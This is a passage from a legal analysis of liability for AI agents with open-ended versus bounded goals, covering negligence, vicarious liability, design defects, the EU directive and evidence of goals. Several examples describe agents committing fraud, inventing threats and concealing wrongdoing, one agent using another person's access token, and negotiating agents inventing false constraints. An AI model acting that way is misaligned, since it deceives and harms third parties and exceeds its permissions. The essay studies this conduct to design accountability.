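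In the last row, negligence liability does not lead the firm to use the bounded agent. Once the firm has hired the clerk, the open-ended agent earns it $115,000 and causes $20,000 of harm. Changing to the bounded agent would cost the firm $15,000 and prevent only another $10,000 of harm, so a court applying the test accurately would not find the firm negligent. The firm would pay no damages and keep $115,000, compared with $100,000 from the bounded agent.

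Plaintiffs' lawyers may have a similar effect. A lawyer needs to find only one precaution that would have prevented the client's harm, and it is easier to argue that the firm should have told the agent "do not threaten anyone who disputes the bill" than that the whole goal was negligent. Firms that lose such cases would probably add exceptions to the instruction one at a time, which would make the agent safer but leave its goal open-ended.

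### Losses that are only financial

A victim may lose before the court considers the instruction. American negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to someone with whom the defendant has no special relationship. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit report. The accountants did not have to pay because the lender was not their client.

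Ramakrishnan applies the rule to an agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Existing law treats the developer much like the accountants, even if it was careless in testing and releasing the model. He thinks this is plainly wrong, but he does not want a general duty to prevent financial loss, because that would expose far too many people to lawsuits. He proposes a narrower duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them, with fraud as the main example.

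The rule is a serious obstacle for people who receive the invoicing firm's demands. Customers may be able to sue under their contracts with the firm. But a stranger who pays a mistaken demand may have no negligence claim, whatever goal the firm gave its agent, so *p* is close to zero for those losses.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives some support for an exception. New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded a third party. The loss was financial, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan uses the case to support a duty on developers. It may support a duty on deployers even better, since a firm that keeps running an agent after a series of false demands is in much the same position as the bank.

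### When the agent's behaviour is enough to reach a jury

Proving what a developer did wrong can require expensive experts, and many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If an AI model behaves in a clearly and seriously flawed way, the plaintiff can take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury may find for the plaintiff but does not have to, and the developer can still show that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version, the jury must find for the plaintiff unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care.

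The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Many American states already have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of an AI malfunction: behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it, such as fraud, and behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. The plaintiff would still have to show that the behaviour caused the loss.

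An agent that invents a court order to frighten a debtor would probably qualify under either definition. The rule does not distinguish between goals, so it would apply equally to a bounded agent that did this. But if open-ended agents commit more fraud, their developers would face more trials and might respond by training models to refuse fraudulent methods or by charging more for open-ended use. Ramakrishnan wrote the rule for developers, so it would directly affect the invoicing firm only if courts extended it to deployers.

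It could also discourage explicit limits. Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) criticises the existing malfunction test in products liability because developers usually write safety objectives as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Any crash then departs from the developer's intention, so the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer that promised its agent would never contact a debtor after 60 days might similarly face a claim over a single late message, while a competitor that promised nothing would not. This objection applies less to Ramakrishnan's version because the developer can defend itself by proving it took care.

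Weil would put the loss on the developer more directly. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. A careful user could not prevent or detect this. Under Rhode Island's SB 358, a 2025 bill that Weil helped to design and that resembles the state's H 8052, the developer would pay for such conduct unless the user or a company that modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The user in this example is protected because they could not have foreseen the fraud, but users will find that harder to claim as more agents with open-ended goals commit fraud.

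### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful in hiring and supervising. Some legal scholars would apply it to AI agents. The invoicing firm would then pay whenever its agent did something that would be a tort if a human collector did it, and nobody would need to prove that the instruction was careless. The firm would choose the bounded agent if the open-ended one caused over $30,000 more in wrongful harm.

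An AI agent's scope of employment could depend on the goal the user gives it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds somebody in an unrelated interaction. Holding the user liable for that fraud would extend the doctrine considerably.

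The broader the goal, the fewer of the agent's interactions are unrelated to it. If the user had asked for a profitable business instead of party supplies, almost any fraud that brought in money would serve the user's purpose. The difference is smaller for invoices, because a false threat of a lawsuit is an attempt to get the bill paid whether the bounded or the open-ended agent sends it. The firm could not escape liability because it had told the bounded agent to use only approved letters. A broader goal probably widens the scope of liability mainly for unusual acts, such as running a scam on strangers to raise cash. Most of the extra cost of the open-ended agent would come from its committing more ordinary wrongs.

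Comparing the use of an AI agent to hiring an independent contractor could reverse the incentive to deploy bounded agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that work as bounded instruments from those with extended authority to plan. In one of its cases, the developer bears the liability because the arrangement resembles hiring an independent contractor. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' torts. A firm that told its agent to maximise cash and let it choose the methods might therefore pay less than one that specified every step.

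Ramakrishnan has several other objections to treating agents as employees. Deciding whether an agent was negligent requires a standard of comparison. A court could compare an invoice agent with careful human collectors, but once most collectors use the same model, its mistakes will be normal by definition. A general-purpose agent may do jobs that no comparable human does. The analogy can also make liability depend on irrelevant technical details. A model that makes up the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible looks negligent, but one that copies the claim from a bad database supplied by its developer may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer is no less at fault.

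He sees less difficulty with intentional torts, since an agent that pursues ends in service of a goal has intentions in the sense the law requires. SB 358 addresses doubts about this by presuming that an AI system had whatever mental state a jury would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the defendant shows otherwise. This matters to the invoicing firm because a victim of fraud can recover purely financial losses. Vicarious liability could therefore cover many of the losses that a victim cannot recover in negligence.

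### Blaming the agent

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. In the dispute that followed, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

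In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, treating its chatbot as part of its website, not as an employee. Although the loss was financial, the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was a customer relying on its information. The case is good evidence that deployers cannot pass responsibility to their software, but the chatbot had a narrow job, so the ruling gives deployers no particular reason to prefer bounded goals. It also does not bind other courts.

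California has put part of this principle into a statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further and would also rule out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Under AB 316, the invoicing firm could not argue that the agent had decided to lie by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the lie. That argument is weaker for a firm that told the agent to maximise cash without limiting how.

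### Immunity for certified or compliant firms

Some proposals would protect companies that meet an official standard. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes one in which the government certifies AI systems. Compliant companies would be safe from most lawsuits, while uncertified AI would carry strict liability. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have given developers certified by state-approved private bodies a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The RISE Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The professionals would remain responsible to their clients.

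Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides a more limited protection. It gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. The defence applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general, so it does not block an ordinary negligence claim by someone the agent has harmed.

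How certification affected the invoicing firm would depend on what the certificate required. If it covered the model's security and accuracy but not the deployer's instructions, and also shielded the deployer from liability, the firm could give a certified agent an open-ended goal and keep $130,000. Liability would then give the firm no reason to choose the bounded agent. If the certificate required a stopping point, the bounded agent would be worth $100,000 with immunity, and the uncertified open-ended agent would be worth $70,000 under strict liability.

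## Whether an open-ended goal can be a design defect

So far the invoicing firm has written its agent's goal itself. Suppose instead the developer sells a debt-collection agent with the goal "Maximise cash recovered" built in. Every buyer gets the same goal, so a person harmed by the agent could sue the developer for a design defect. The firm would usually not be liable for the defect because it only uses the product. A company that resold the agent could be, since American law extends this liability to everyone in the chain of distribution, as Ramakrishnan notes.

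Product liability would not cover most of the harm in the invoice example. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, sellers of defective products are liable for harm to persons or property, and someone who pays a mistaken demand has lost only money. Suppose instead that the firm rents out freezers and its agent can switch them off remotely when a customer pays late. The agent wrongly switches off the freezer of a customer who has already paid, and the customer's food spoils. The bounded agent is also technically able to switch off freezers, but its approved steps do not include doing so.

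### Whether an agent is a product

Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether AI models are products or services, but some recent decisions have treated software as a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main decision on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included missing features such as age checks. The judge did not decide whether any of them made the app defective, or rule on what the developer had trained the chatbot to pursue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed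 the decision.

More autonomy could weaken the case for calling an agent a product. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue that software resembles both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. They suggest that negligence and vicarious liability may suit such agents better. If courts agreed, design-defect claims that would apply to a simple tool might not apply to an agent that chose its own methods.

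The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. It would make deployers liable mainly when they substantially modify a system or dangerously misuse it. Giving an open-ended goal to an agent sold for that purpose would probably not count as either. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The two American tests

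Florida courts use both of the main American tests for a design defect, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

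The consumer-expectations test works badly for the freezer customer because the consumers of a debt-collection agent are the firms that buy it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which people injured by a bomb sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used to make it. The court dismissed the claim partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a firm that buys an agent to maximise cash may expect it to be aggressive.

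Under the risk-utility test, the customer would have to make an argument with four steps:

1. The agent's goal had no stopping point.
2. A bounded version was practicable when the developer sold the agent.
3. The bounded version would have saved the food.
4. The bounded version would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented.

The first step is simple if the developer wrote the goal into the product, though a plaintiff still has to obtain the text, a problem the next section covers. This step alone is not enough to win the case. Under Florida law, a manufacturer is not liable merely because a safer design existed, as long as the design it chose is not unreasonably dangerous.

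The second step also looks easy, because the two agents can use the same model and tools and differ by only a few lines of text. Evidence that competitors already sell agents with stopping points would help.

The third step depends on which limit the plaintiff proposes. If the agent switched off the freezer 40 days after sending the bill, an instruction to stop after 60 days would not have saved the food, but a list of approved steps would have, provided the agent kept to it. The section on causation covers the harder cases.

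The bounded agent passes the fourth step if the jury counts all the harm it prevents, because, as in the negligence comparison, it prevents $50,000 of expected harm at a cost of $30,000. Suppose only $20,000 of that harm is spoiled food, and the rest is money that people paid on mistaken demands. If the jury counts only the kinds of harm that products liability covers, the limit costs $30,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm, and the claim fails.

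A developer also sells one design to many buyers, so a jury might consider all the buyers together. Suppose 100 firms buy the agent and a stopping point would cost each $30,000 a year. The stopping point would prevent $10,000 of property damage at each of the 60 firms that rent to businesses, and $50,000 at each of the 40 that rent to households.

| Alternative design | Earnings lost | Property damage prevented | Passes? |
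|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point for every buyer | $3.0 million | $2.6 million | No |
| Stopping point only for household accounts | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | Yes |

A good lawyer would propose the second design. The developer might respond by setting a limit for household accounts and leaving the goal open-ended for everyone else. Products liability would then lead developers to deploy bounded agents only where the limits prevent more damage than they cost, which is probably the right result if the figures are accurate. But a jury would have to estimate those figures, and the developer may be the only party with the data.

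The burden of proof could decide such a close case. In Florida the plaintiff must prove the case for the alternative design. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must prove only that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing harm. The plaintiff then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had.

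### A safer version or a different product

The developer's best reply is probably that a bounded agent is a different product. A motorcycle manufacturer does not have to sell cars just because cars are safer, and a seller of software that maximises recoveries could argue that it does not have to sell software that sends reminders.

The Restatement discusses this problem using a toy gun that shoots hard rubber pellets. Toy guns that shoot water or soft pellets could be reasonable alternatives. But if realism matters enough to buyers, a court may compare the gun only with others that shoot hard pellets, and then there is no safer alternative. The result depends on how broadly the court describes the product. A bounded agent is a safer version of "software that collects invoices", but no agent with a stopping point can qualify as a version of "software that recovers as much cash as possible".

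A plaintiff who loses this argument has few other options. Under the Restatement, a court might find a product defective without an alternative design if the product has "low social utility and high degree of danger", but according to Ramakrishnan, courts are generally unwilling to do so unless it has very little social value. Open-ended agents as a category would be hard to describe that way, since some look for new drugs or faster software, and even the debt-collection agent recovers money that people owe.

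The narrow description seems artificial for most agents. Buyers of the debt-collection agent want their bills paid, and the bounded version does this for most of them with the same model, tools and screens. But a court could accept that the versions are the same kind of product and still reject the bounded one because it is less useful. In *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2008), New York's highest court considered a claim that cigarette companies should have sold only cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. The plaintiffs had evidence that these were safer, but lost because they had not shown that smokers would find them acceptable. The court reasoned that a cigarette's function is to give the smoker pleasure, so one that did not do this was not an alternative.

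A developer could similarly argue that its agent's function is to make money. The bounded agent earns 23% less than the open-ended one. The law sets no fixed percentage that an alternative design may lose, and a jury that only weighed costs against benefits would accept a 23% loss if it prevented enough harm. *Adamo* suggests that some judges would rule out that comparison when the safety measure removes what the buyer was paying for. The plaintiff's chances are better if the limit affects a minor part of the product, such as the power to switch off freezers, than if the agent's whole selling point is that it never stops looking for more, as with a trading agent.

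### Autopilot and the missing limit

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest a court has come to treating the lack of a limit on an automated system as a design defect. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through a stop sign at about 62 mph into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let McGee turn Autopilot on anyway.

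The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have done so and chose not to, and the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, testified that General Motors and Ford confined their systems to controlled highways. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, had already recommended such a limit to Tesla. Tesla replied that no industry standard required one. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claim go to a jury, holding that following industry standards is evidence of a safe design but doesn't prove it.

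The plaintiffs also criticised how Autopilot dealt with inattentive drivers. If McGee ignored its warnings, it locked him out, but only until he shifted into park and back into drive. It had locked him out 23 times in the three months he owned the car. One expert thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was pending in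 July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The harm, measured by total compensatory damages including the driver's share, was $129 million. Tesla would pay a third of that without the punitive award and 188% with it. In the invoice example, a company chose the bounded agent only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm. An appeals court could therefore agree that the design was defective and still remove most of the incentive to choose a bounded design by cutting the punitive damages.

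The trial was about missing limits on Autopilot's use, and nobody argued that Autopilot was trying to achieve too much. Restricting the roads where it works resembles restricting an agent's permissions, and a longer lockout resembles requiring supervision. Restricting the roads would also have left Autopilot just as useful where Tesla meant people to use it, whereas the debt-collection agent's stopping point costs money on accounts that it was built to collect. The case therefore helps more with a claim that the agent should not have been able to switch off freezers than with a claim that it should have stopped trying to collect.

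Business groups have asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations, including one that represents insurers, argues that a jury must judge a design by what was known and available when the product was made. It says the missing features were not common in 2019, that ordinary consumers would not have expected them, and that some had drawbacks, such as making cars brake for nonexistent hazards. It also notes that the plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needed these features, not that every car did. Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, even though such systems may save lives.

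The brief's last point applies to agents, but with a different result. A developer worried about design-defect claims could replace a debt-collection agent that has a built-in goal with a general-purpose agent that takes instructions from the customer. A debt-collection firm would then instruct it to "maximise cash recovered". The agent would do the same harm, but the developer would have a better defence.

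### Social media and the goal of maximising engagement

The objective behind the social media cases looks more like an open-ended goal, because a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its app has no level of use that counts as enough. In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a young woman claimed that the companies had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Section 230, a provision of federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided this protection by attacking the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

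In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, by Huamani and Ortutay, reports that the jury found the companies negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms. The verdict was therefore about negligent design, not strict liability for a defective product. In 2023 the California court handling these cases had ruled that social media platforms are not products under state law, while a federal judge in the same state decided that some of their features could be. Ramakrishnan cites both rulings as evidence that the courts are divided.

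Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says Kuhl accepted that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in the harm and that Meta had not adequately warned young users. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

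The jury judged specific product features. The objective of maximising engagement was presented as an explanation of why the companies had built those features, and the plaintiff's lawyer Mark Lanier called the result "the engineering of addiction". Infinite scroll removes the user's stopping point rather than the software's, because the page no longer ends. The jury did not have to decide whether software that maximises engagement is defective because its goal is open-ended.

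A freezer customer's lawyer could likewise call the remote shut-off or the endless messages the defect, and use the instruction to maximise cash to show why the developer built them in. A jury would probably find this more persuasive than an argument about goals in general. The developer could then comply by removing the feature while keeping the goal.

### The developer's design or the deployer's instruction

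A design-defect claim requires something the developer designed. Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can plausibly count. His example is a prompt that tells a model to put great weight on pleasing the user and so leads it to agree with a person's delusions. An instruction in a finished product to maximise cash should count for the same reason.

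A tendency that the model learned in training is harder to treat as a design defect. For example, the developer might tell the agent to stop after 60 days, but the model keeps pressing for payment anyway. Training is largely an automated search by trial and error, so in Ramakrishnan's view developers discover rather than design a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He thinks that asking a jury about "an alternative design" would be confusing when the real complaint is that the developer did too little testing, which a negligence claim addresses directly.

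Herbosch says courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, because they come from training rather than from a fault in one unit. He proposes treating poor training data more like a manufacturing defect, for which the developer is liable even if it was careful. The plaintiff would then not need to propose a bounded alternative, and the developer would have a reason to prevent harmful behaviour whatever goal it had given the agent.

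If the firm typed the goal itself, the plaintiff would have to argue that the developer should have prevented it from doing so. Both American tests cover reasonably foreseeable uses, and a developer of business agents can easily foresee that customers will tell them to make as much money as possible. Tesla's experience suggests that a warning in the manual may not be enough when the software could have enforced the limit. Selling stopping points as an optional setting might not protect the developer either. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) describes *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks*, which involved a heavy truck that lacked an optional collision-avoidance system. The court let the victims take their design-defect claim against the manufacturer to a jury.

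There is a good case for holding the deployer responsible instead. Gabison and Xian note that many scholars favour making AI providers liable because users often cannot spot a defect in an agent or change how it works. That reasoning applies to the model's training, but users can inspect and edit an instruction they wrote themselves. Gabison and Xian also point out that providers may be unable to anticipate how customers will use their agents. Herbosch adds that putting the whole burden on developers could discourage them from releasing useful but imperfect tools.

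A design-defect claim over a goal seems most promising against the maker of a specialised product that comes with an open-ended goal or encourages one. It is weak against the developer of a general-purpose agent that follows a customer's typed instruction. That developer could restrict some goals, but it would have to judge in advance which instructions were too open-ended, and many open-ended instructions would be harmless.

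### Where products liability does not apply

Products liability generally requires a sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses its own unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a person's delusions about his brother and leads him to attack the brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the model, so the brother would have to sue for negligence. Similarly, an invoicing firm that built its own open-ended agent would have no products liability for it. A larger firm could avoid products liability by building its agent in-house, though this would be expensive if it had no other reason to do so.

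Open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, can fall outside products liability for the same reason. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability may apply if the developer publishes the weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not if it has no commercial motive. Extending the rules to non-commercial releases could also make a hobbyist liable for building a free app on a defective model. And once the weights are public, anyone can give the model a new goal, so a stopping point the developer added would be easy to remove.

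He also worries that the law's focus on consumers distorts how courts weigh other people's interests. He notes that car makers often put passengers' safety well ahead of pedestrians'. A limit on the debt-collection agent costs the buyer money but protects other people, so a court that thought mainly about the buyer would undervalue the limit. He would prefer negligence law, under which the developer owes care to everyone it might foreseeably injure.

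Suing for a design defect may even damage a negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find the manufacturer's design negligent if the design was not defective. A freezer customer who failed to prove that a bounded agent was a reasonable alternative could therefore lose the argument that the developer had been careless. This would be a bad result if the real problem was that nobody monitored the agent.

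### The European test

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) avoids several of these difficulties. It covers software and does not require a plaintiff to propose an alternative design. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The test is what the public can reasonably expect, so a developer could not defend an aggressive agent by saying that its buyers wanted one. Ramakrishnan suggests that the wording of the previous directive, from 1985, already had this advantage over the American focus on consumers.

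Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This could make it risky to sell an agent that chooses its own sub-goals, since the developer could not easily defend itself by arguing that it never intended the harmful sub-goal. However, the directive does not mention stopping points, and an agent that has one could also be defective.

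The 1985 directive still covers agents put on sale before the new rules apply on 9 December 2026, unless they are substantially modified. A software update or the system's own continued learning can count as a substantial modification. The new directive also makes some facts easier to prove, as the section on causation explains. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exclusion similar to the American limit on open-weight models.

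The directive's main weakness for the invoice example is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It does not cover property used exclusively for work, or purely financial losses. A household could therefore claim for its spoiled food, but a restaurant could not claim for its stock, and neither could use the directive to recover money paid on a false demand. The directive would give a European developer a reason to keep its agent away from household freezers, but little reason to limit how much cash the agent tries to collect.

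## What a court can learn about an agent's goal

Negligence and design-defect claims can depend on an agent's goal, and the examples so far have assumed that the court knows it. Suppose the invoicing firm's agent sends false threats and the firm denies telling it to maximise cash. The victims must then prove what the instruction was before they can argue that giving it was careless.

Let *q* be the probability that victims can prove the instruction, and let *p* still be the probability that a court then calls it careless. The open-ended agent is worth $130,000 − $60,000*pq* to the firm, so the bounded agent is more profitable only when *pq* is above 50%. If *q* is below 50%, the firm would choose the open-ended agent even if every court would call the instruction careless.

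### Outcome, permissions, instruction and learned goal

A court could examine the harm the agent did, the permissions it had, the instruction the firm wrote, or the goal the trained model pursued. These do not always match, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What the court examines | Main evidence | Value as evidence of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Complaints, refunds, records of losses | Indirect |
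| Permissions | Access settings, spending limits, account logs | Very little |
| Written instruction | Prompts, task files, scoring rules | Strong if complete and dated |
| Learned goal | Training records, tests of the model | Weak at present |

Victims can usually prove the outcome because they have copies of the demands they received. But many goals could lead to the same harm. A bounded agent with an out-of-date customer list would also send demands to people who had already paid. A pattern of behavior tells a court more about the agent's goal than a single mistake does. If the agent's threats became more frequent as invoices got older, pressure to collect would be a better explanation than a bad list.

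Access settings are good evidence of what the firm allowed on a given date, though the firm may have changed them after the first complaint. An agent can also reach more than its settings allow, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it found and used someone else's access token.

The written instruction is the best evidence of whether a goal has a limit, but it may be in several places, including the developer's system prompt, the firm's task file, messages staff typed during the task, and any score the firm uses to rate the agent's work. A task file might tell the agent to stop after 60 days while a dashboard the agent can read ranks each run by cash recovered. A court that saw only the task file would think the goal was bounded.

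The learned goal is the hardest to establish, because training can give a model tendencies that nobody wrote down. Training records show what the developer rewarded, which may not be what the model learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which a game-playing system was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

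### Whether the law needs to look inside the model

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts can avoid having to determine a model's goal. Today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that requires intention might let people escape liability by using AI. For companies and other bodies that have no single mind, the law already either ascribes an intention or judges conduct by an objective standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both approaches for AI, with courts presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and holding the people who design, maintain and use it to objective standards.

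They also explain that the law sometimes asks what a human defendant actually intended because a stricter rule might deter people from lawful and valuable speech or conduct. Software has no such liberty to protect, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

The firm's instruction still matters under this approach because a person wrote it. Ayres and Balkin discuss someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true. They would treat the prompt as proof of actual malice, the state of mind that American libel law requires when the target is a public figure. Similarly, a manager who tells an agent to frighten debtors shows an intention to frighten them. The instruction "Maximise cash recovered" is weaker evidence of intent because it mentions nothing wrongful, and the court would have to ask whether a reasonable firm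 would have written it.

Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion from how courts treat human error. When somebody sues an employer for poor supervision, the court considers evidence such as accident rates and the quality of training. It does not need to understand the employee's neuroscience, and he thinks it does not need to understand a model's internals either. For the invoicing firm, the equivalent evidence would be how often the agent sent false demands, whether anybody tested the instruction, and what managers did about complaints. But an error rate means little without a comparison, and few firms will have run both a bounded and an open-ended agent on similar accounts.

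Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine an AI system's features as evidence about the people responsible for it. They do not want AI itself to become a legal person. The system's goal-directedness would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. The evidence of intent includes reward functions, which are the rules that score a system during training, and the data that developers use to adjust a model.

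In their view, a reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A broader goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. The instruction to maximise cash is probably one of these broader goals. They also suggest that a company cannot credibly call a harm unforeseeable if its own system logged a prediction of it. If the invoicing firm's software had flagged a letter as a likely false threat and the firm sent it anyway, the log would be very damaging to the firm's defence.

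The weak point of Mukherjee and Chang's method is that it treats a system's objective as the encoded will of its creators. That works well for a pricing program with a formula to maximise, but less well for a language model, whose behaviour on a particular job comes partly from training unrelated to that job. The method is therefore most convincing when it relies on documents that people wrote.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would infer an AI agent's purpose from its conduct, as courts do with people. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the contract because his words and behaviour seemed serious. To test whether AI agents show similar signs of purpose, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a small web service in 50 trials, in a test environment that produced problems such as missing software and corrupted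 settings. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to another goal, even when it gave up. They compare this behaviour with the persistence from which criminal courts infer purpose.

But building a web service is a bounded task. The experiment therefore suggests that persistence is evidence of a goal, but not evidence that the goal is unlimited. A better test for a limit would be to see what an agent does after it has achieved enough. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated software licences 100 times, one instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. They invented budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to. This suggests that an open-ended commercial goal can lead to deception, but the experiment included no comparison with agents given an acceptable price at which to stop. Claude Code also built and ran both experiments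 with little human direction, which an opposing lawyer would probably raise as an objection to the evidence.

For most claims against a deployer, the objective approach seems better. It relies on evidence that courts already know how to use, and victims don't have to wait for scientists to settle what goals models have. The learned goal matters mainly when the deployer shows that its instruction was reasonable and blames the harm on the model's failure to follow it.

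### An unlimited instruction inside tight permissions

Suppose the firm admits that it told the agent to maximise cash recovered, but the agent can only draft letters, and a clerk checks each one before it goes out. A jury may find the short instruction easier to understand than the access settings, and so blame the firm for a goal the agent had little power to pursue.

Under an objective standard, the court should judge the whole arrangement. In the earlier negligence comparison, once the firm had hired the clerk, switching to the bounded agent would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented. The instruction is good evidence that the goal was open-ended, but on those figures the firm was not careless to use it.

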